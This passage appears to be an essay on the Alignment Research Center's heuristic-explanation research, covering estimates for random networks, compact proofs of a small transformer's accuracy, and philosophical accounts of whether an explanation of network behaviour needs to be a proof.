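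Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256, comparing each estimate with the average of about 17 billion random runs. The algorithms' advantage over sampling shrank with depth. With two hidden layers, the best were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware.

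The method does especially well on rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a number in the last layer exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a chance of around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. A sample of that many runs would include such an event only about once in a hundred times, and would otherwise give an estimate of zero.

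### Trained networks

None of this carries over directly to a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. The estimator can safely drop high-order cumulants in a random network because the low-order ones account for most of what matters. But a few particular high-order cumulants may be much more important after training, and the estimator then needs extra input specifying which ones to track.

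Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, with layers of 8 numbers, to imitate a random network with layers of 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are only reliable for random weights. ARC said it had made substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights, but it had not solved even that case.

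One of ARC's ideas for the advice is to describe a more structured way of choosing weights at random, from which the trained weights could have been a typical draw. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to solve even toy examples would be a bad sign. Finished networks may also be impossible to analyze in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be disguised so well that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. This is one reason ARC wants to watch the training instead.

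Another problem is that the results for random networks assume a known input distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the questions from samples, because nature hasn't been optimized to fool us. It would still insist on a mechanistic analysis of the network, because training might have optimized the network to do so, but it has spent very little time on how to combine that analysis with sampling.

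Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. The largest language models have billions or trillions.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says it is very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, including the behavior of large networks. He gives less than even odds that finding such an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time. At present, he writes, the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem is to run it and count.

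### Compact proofs

One trained network has both heuristic and rigorous explanations, so the two can be compared. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They trained it 151 times from different random starting points, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. A compact proof establishes something about a network's behavior in far fewer steps than checking every input, and here there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million.

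Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. It then mostly copies the numbers with the most weight. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, for example, it puts about 53% of the weight on the 50 and 47% on the three 49s together.

They then used this understanding to write 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof. Each gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetical operations needed to calculate the bound. These are three of them, with the average bound over the 151 networks:

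| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof, a proof by exhaustion, runs the network on every input, so its bound is the true accuracy. It requires no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the network has separate parts for weighting numbers and for copying them, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It requires checking only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and possibly one other. If the network gives the right answer on all the simpler sequences made from an input's numbers, even in the worst order, it also gives the right answer on that input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force, while the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

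The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more weight almost regardless of the rest of the input. They are about 16 times shorter still, but the accuracy they guarantee falls to 70%. At this length, the guarantee depends heavily on how the proof handles whatever the explanation leaves out. A proof of similar length that bounds these leftovers more crudely guarantees an accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

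So understanding the mechanism made much shorter proofs possible, and Gross and colleagues found some evidence that a more faithful description of the network also gives a tighter bound for a given proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also cites later papers on compact proofs, presents the method as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. We give the explanation to a program that turns it into a proof of a worst-case bound. A tight bound shows that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof shows that it is simple. ARC regards these two measures as counterparts of the two parts of surprise accounting, which has the advantage of measuring both in bits.

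The bounds get looser because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 1. If we know nothing else about them, a proof has to allow for a total change of 100. But if their directions are unrelated, the total is typically only about 10. Gross and colleagues call such unexplained effects structureless errors, and identify how they build up from one part of a network to the next as a key challenge for the method.

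ARC supported this work but thinks proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. To use the 10 instead of the 100, a proof would have to show that the effects are unrelated, and mathematicians find it very hard to prove a lack of structure, such as the normality of π. In a heuristic argument, we presume there is no structure until someone points it out. Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, wrote a heuristic argument for the same network that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the argument's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs.

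If the cubic proof gives 95% for one of these networks, the network's accuracy on these inputs is at least 95%, and no later discovery about the network can change that. Wu's estimate may be closer to the truth, but it could be too high or too low, and a newly discovered pattern in the weights could change it. The theorem about random MLPs does give a guarantee for a heuristic method, but only about its average error over random weights, so it would allow a large error for a few unusual networks, such as trained ones.

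The difference is greatest for rare failures. ARC imagines a failure that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of failure is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling failures would take around 10¹⁸ random runs, but estimating the chance of each condition separately would take only about three million in total. A proof that doesn't establish independence can still guarantee that the chance of failure is at most one in a million, because the failure can't happen more often than any one of its conditions. If the conditions have a common cause, as X and Y had a common input, the true chance could be as high as one in a million. The heuristic estimate would then be too low by a factor of a trillion, but the guarantee would still hold.

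## Do the accounts support separating explanation from proof for networks?

ARC's view that a network behavior can have an explanation without a proof combines four claims:

1. A proof of a network behavior may fail to explain it.
2. An explanation of the behavior may fall short of a proof.
3. An explanation may rest on presumptions that could be false.
4. An explanation may be one that no human can grasp.

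Philosophers have begun to ask related questions about mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms inside trained networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts and refine its methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe what explanations in the field should be like. ARC distinguishes its own work from mechanistic interpretability, so these arguments apply to ARC's work only indirectly.

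Steiner, Kitcher, Lange and Baker were writing about mathematics, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their accounts, not positions they have taken. An explanation that relies on a true but unproved presumption merely falls short of proof, so the table shows whether an explanation still works when a presumption is false.

| Account | Can a proof fail to explain? | Can an explanation fall short of proof? | Can it survive a false presumption? | Can it be beyond human readers? |
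|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Yes | Yes | Only if the falsehood makes no difference | Yes |
| Unification (Kitcher) | Probably | Yes, if it follows from accepted premises | Only while people accept the presumption | Yes, if its patterns recur |
| Salient features (Lange) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as an idealization | Not if the readers have to be human |
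| Accidents (Baker) | Yes | Only if a unified proof exists | Only if the proof doesn't need it | Yes |

### Checking every input

Running a network on every input is a proof by exhaustion, and on most of the accounts such proofs explain poorly or not at all. For Lange, the list of results may explain nothing, and for Baker it explains the behavior only from the bottom up. On an understanding account, the list fails to explain the behavior because no reader could grasp all of it and because it doesn't connect the results with one another.

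*Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is more willing to count a proof as an explanation. It considers the full record of a network's calculations on one input, which is a formal proof that the network gives a certain output. This record meets all four of their conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability: it is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, gives a causal chain without gaps, and makes predictions that a test could refute. But they consider it a bad explanation, because it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new.

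The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the record explains one output and a claim about a network's behavior covers many. On a dependence account, the record also falls short for one output, because it doesn't separate what the output depends on from what it doesn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a small change to a single weight typically makes no difference to how well a network performs, but the record lists every weight, as if someone explained a fire by listing all the gases in the room.

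Kitcher's theory gives the least secure answer. "Run the network on each input, compare the output with the right answer, and count the matches" is a single argument pattern, and it yields the accuracy of every network that has finitely many inputs. Few patterns could produce more conclusions, so Kitcher would have to reject it as not stringent enough, which is also his only reply to the transfer proofs in real algebraic geometry.

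### An explanation and a check

If a network has finitely many inputs, every true statement about its outputs has a proof, since we could in principle check every input. This makes networks different from Chebyshev's bias, where nobody knows whether the unproved assumptions can be proved. With a network, we could in principle turn any correct explanation of its behavior into a proof by adding an exhaustive check at the end. The check would make the conclusion certain but wouldn't improve the explanation. So an explanation may be complete even if it isn't a proof.

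Dependence accounts, Lange's account and understanding accounts are all compatible with separating explanation from proof. Kitcher requires an explanation to be a valid argument, which seems to exclude estimates. But the premises only have to be accepted, and people may accept statements that nobody has proved. So we can rewrite a heuristic argument as a deduction by adding its presumptions as premises. Rubinstein and Sarnak's argument about primes already has this form.

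Baker's definition causes more trouble, because an explanation followed by millions of separate checks isn't a unified proof. If a behavior has no better proof than that, the definition makes it an accident, however good the heuristic argument for it is. That seems too strict, just as it did for an unprovable Goldbach conjecture. Baker could drop the requirement of a proof and keep his main idea, that accidents are truths without explanations.

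### Does an explanation have to be true?

Philosophers usually require an explanation to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel's influential theory requires a scientific explanation to be a valid argument from true premises, at least one of which is a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require explanations to refer to real things. In one of their examples, someone explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation is causal, but it fails because there is no aether. They contrast explanations that cite real causes with ones that use idealizations to make something predictable or easier to grasp.

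An independence presumption is a default, so we might not want to treat it as part of the explanation at all. On this view, the explanation is only the structure that someone points out. The circuit with X = a AND b and Y = a AND c is a good test. If b and c are unrelated, X and Y are both 1 an eighth of the time, and their shared input a explains why the figure isn't a sixteenth. Now suppose that b and c are connected after all:

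- If c always equals b, X and Y are both 1 a quarter of the time.
- If c is always the opposite of b, X and Y are never both 1.

X and Y share an input in both cases. When c equals b, this is part of the reason they are both 1 so often. When c is the opposite of b, the shared input explains nothing about the result, and taking it into account moves the estimate from a sixteenth to an eighth, further from the right answer of 0. So whether a true statement about structure explains the result depends on what else is going on in the circuit.

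The presumptions behind the estimate don't all have to be true, either. Suppose that b and c are independent when a is 1 but always equal when a is 0. Overall they agree three quarters of the time, so the presumption that they are independent is false. But X and Y are still both 1 exactly an eighth of the time, and for the same reason as before. The explanation depends on b and c being independent only when a is 1, because they don't affect X and Y when a is 0.

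The explanation therefore seems to be the structure together with a claim that no other structure matters to this result. That claim has to be true, at least approximately, but it doesn't need a proof. This fits a dependence account well. It probably fits Lange's too, since a proof or argument can exploit a feature of the setup only if the setup has it. Kitcher might count an argument from a false presumption as explanatory as long as people accepted it. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos connect understanding with knowledge, and nobody can know something false. But a reader could know that treating two quantities as unrelated is close enough for some purpose, so their account could still allow idealizations.

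*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives another interpretation of the presumption, in which quantities are "subjectively" uncorrelated if a smart gambler with limited computing power would bet as if they were. Such a gambler might give even odds that the trillionth digit of π is even, and see no connection between that digit and the next election. If the presumption only describes the gambler's bets, finding a connection later doesn't make it false. It can then justify an estimate of the network's behavior, but it can't be part of the reason for that behavior, because our failure to notice a connection between two parts of a network doesn't make the network fail less often.

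ARC doesn't seem to need false presumptions to explain anything. It accepts that heuristic arguments are sometimes wrong, and claims that when one fails, a more sophisticated argument explains why. For example, one of the two presumptions behind its estimate about prime factors is provable. The other, that different numbers are unrelated in this respect, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis but hasn't been proved. If that second presumption were false, ARC would expect some further structure to explain why, and the original argument would have been a failed attempt at an explanation.

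### Could explanation be a property of proofs?

Someone could accept all this and still think that ARC distinguishes explanation from proof in the wrong place. Work on compact proofs suggests that a good explanation of a network is what makes a short proof with a tight bound possible. If an observation about the mechanism makes the proof no shorter and the bound no tighter, it is unclear what the observation explains. On this view, a heuristic argument is an unfinished proof, and proofs explain to different degrees.

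Proofs also protect against explanations that only sound right. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams who studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model that proposed inconsistent mechanisms. It also cites work showing that some plausible explanations correspond to nothing inside the network. A proof based on a false explanation must make up for the explanation's mistakes to reach a valid bound, which makes the bound looser or the proof longer. Heuristic arguments lack this protection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the compact-proof method a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but add that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

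ARC replies that a proof must also allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. If the omitted parts have no structure, there is nothing more to explain, but they can still make the bound too loose to be useful, as happened with one of the proofs about the small transformer.

Heuristic arguments can also be formal. ARC hopes the advice in its no-coincidence conjecture could be written in a formal language for describing structure, so that the verifier would check the advice much as a proof checker checks proofs. This would give some protection against bad explanations, though less than a proof does.

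A proof can also be short and give a tight bound without explaining the result. The area formula for 355/113 − π provides such a proof, but it gives no reason why the two numbers should be close. The evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds comes mainly from small networks, so it can't rule out a similar trick for a large network, though perhaps nobody could construct one without understanding the network.

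The proof-based view seems to offer a good test of an explanation but the wrong definition of one. If an explanation leads to a short proof with a tight bound, we have a strong reason to think it has captured something real. If it doesn't, the explanation may be bad, or it may leave out many small effects that mostly cancel.

### Explanations that no human can read

In its post on the no-coincidence principle, ARC says it wants explanations that an algorithm can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures. It isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand, because it doesn't think we can safely assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. But in the same post, ARC also says that if the digits of π were biased, there ought to be something a person could say that would make us respond, "Oh, I get it now", which sounds like an understanding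 account.

If an explanation has to help human readers understand something, an object like this isn't an explanation. Counting the algorithm as the reader probably doesn't help, because an estimator that multiplies and adds numbers doesn't seem to understand anything better afterwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations compress observations in a way that helps someone understand them. They point out that a zip file also compresses information but doesn't obviously help us understand it better than the original file does. ARC's explanations do more than a zip file, since they are supposed to let an estimator work out how a network behaves on inputs nobody has tried. But using information this way isn't understanding in the sense that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos have in mind.

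A dependence account allows unreadable explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's theory partly agrees with it. They say that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match what happens in each layer, and matching only the outputs isn't enough. None of this depends on what people can understand. But they also say that the best explanation for a person depends on the person's concepts and what they want to use the explanation for.

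They take seriously the possibility that networks use "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which humans could never understand. If there are many, interpretability can't achieve its goal. The field therefore relies on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is roughly that humans can understand most of the important behavior of systems like these. They offer no argument that the principle is true, and ask others to state it precisely and try to prove it. ARC's project doesn't depend on it, which is an advantage of ARC's definition.

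The other accounts are less definite. Kitcher sets no limit on the length of an argument, so a very long one could explain if its patterns also appear elsewhere. There is some evidence of such patterns, since language models seem to reuse a mechanism called an induction head for many tasks. A mechanism that occurs in only one network would add a pattern to the store without replacing any others. Lange requires the result to have a feature that people find striking, but the matching feature in the setup might be hidden in the weights. He also says we can see a proof's explanatory power by examining its details, which is hard to apply to a proof nobody can examine.

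This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation". ARC needs its estimates to be accurate, and it could call the estimator's input something else. But two difficulties would remain.

One question is why we should expect explanations that nobody can understand to exist. Gowers trusts the no-coincidence principle because so many surprising facts turned out to have reasons. Mathematicians came to understand those reasons, and a reason that nobody can understand would never appear in that record. To extend the principle to such reasons, we have to assume that the known reasons existed before anyone found them and that our ability to understand them was incidental. The match between the j-function and the Monster group supports this up to a point, since it presumably had a reason before anyone found it, but people did eventually find that reason.

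The other difficulty is checking an explanation that is neither a proof nor readable. Nobody can read every case in the proof of the four-color theorem, but a proof assistant has verified every step. A heuristic argument can't be verified that way, but a person who understands it can look for a connection it has missed. Neither check works for an explanation that is both heuristic and unreadable. One could test whether the estimator agrees with sampling on ordinary quantities, but ARC most wants estimates of rare failures, where sampling is least able to reveal a mistake. So it is harder to defend both claims, that explanations may be unreadable and that they needn't be proofs, than to defend either alone.

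### Is the behavior an accident?

A network might also have no unified explanation because its behavior has many unrelated causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect at least some structure. They start from an argument in the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted new observations so well without being approximately true. Similarly, they say, it would be a miracle if networks did so well on new inputs without having learned something about the structure of the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation of a network correctly predicts what happens in every layer, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be completely wrong.

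This is close to the no-coincidence principle and has a similar limit. It supports the conclusion that some structure exists, but not that a single structure is behind everything the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks may memorize some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", although there is evidence that some networks have learned genuine algorithms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network answers a million yes-or-no questions correctly by using 50 unrelated rules, each covering 20,000 questions. With no explanation, a million correct answers amount to a million bits of surprise. If each rule takes 20 bits to describe, all 50 take only 1,000 bits, so by ARC's accounting the rules are an excellent explanation. By Baker's count, a proof that uses the rules has 50 separate cases, which makes the behavior somewhat accidental. The rules explain each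 group of answers, but not why 50 unrelated rules all turn out to be right.

Training explains why we have a network that answers correctly, because it favored whatever rules gave correct answers. It is also a much closer common cause than the water on the early Earth that Baker mentions in connection with prayer and rain. But training doesn't give the network's behavior a unified proof. The behavior is a mathematical fact about a function with fixed weights, and it would be just as true if someone had typed in those weights at random.

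ARC has considered including the training process in an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, fully describes the finished network, despite its enormous number of weights. But to prove from this description that the network plays well, we might still have to run the training and then examine the network's play position by position. ARC suggests adding longer programs that run faster, which could make the description more useful. Whether they would also give one reason that covers the separate positions depends on what the programs contain.

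It matters whether a behavior is accidental because people usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried. *Evaluating Explanations* gives the hypothetical example of a school board whose members in 1964 were all bald. That general statement is true but isn't a law, so it gives us no reason to expect the next member to be bald. Similarly, a network's memorized answers give us no reason to expect it to get a new question right. In the network with 50 rules, each rule can also apply to new questions of the kind it covers. The network's behavior is still partly an accident in Baker's sense, but the explanation gives us some idea of which new questions it will get right.
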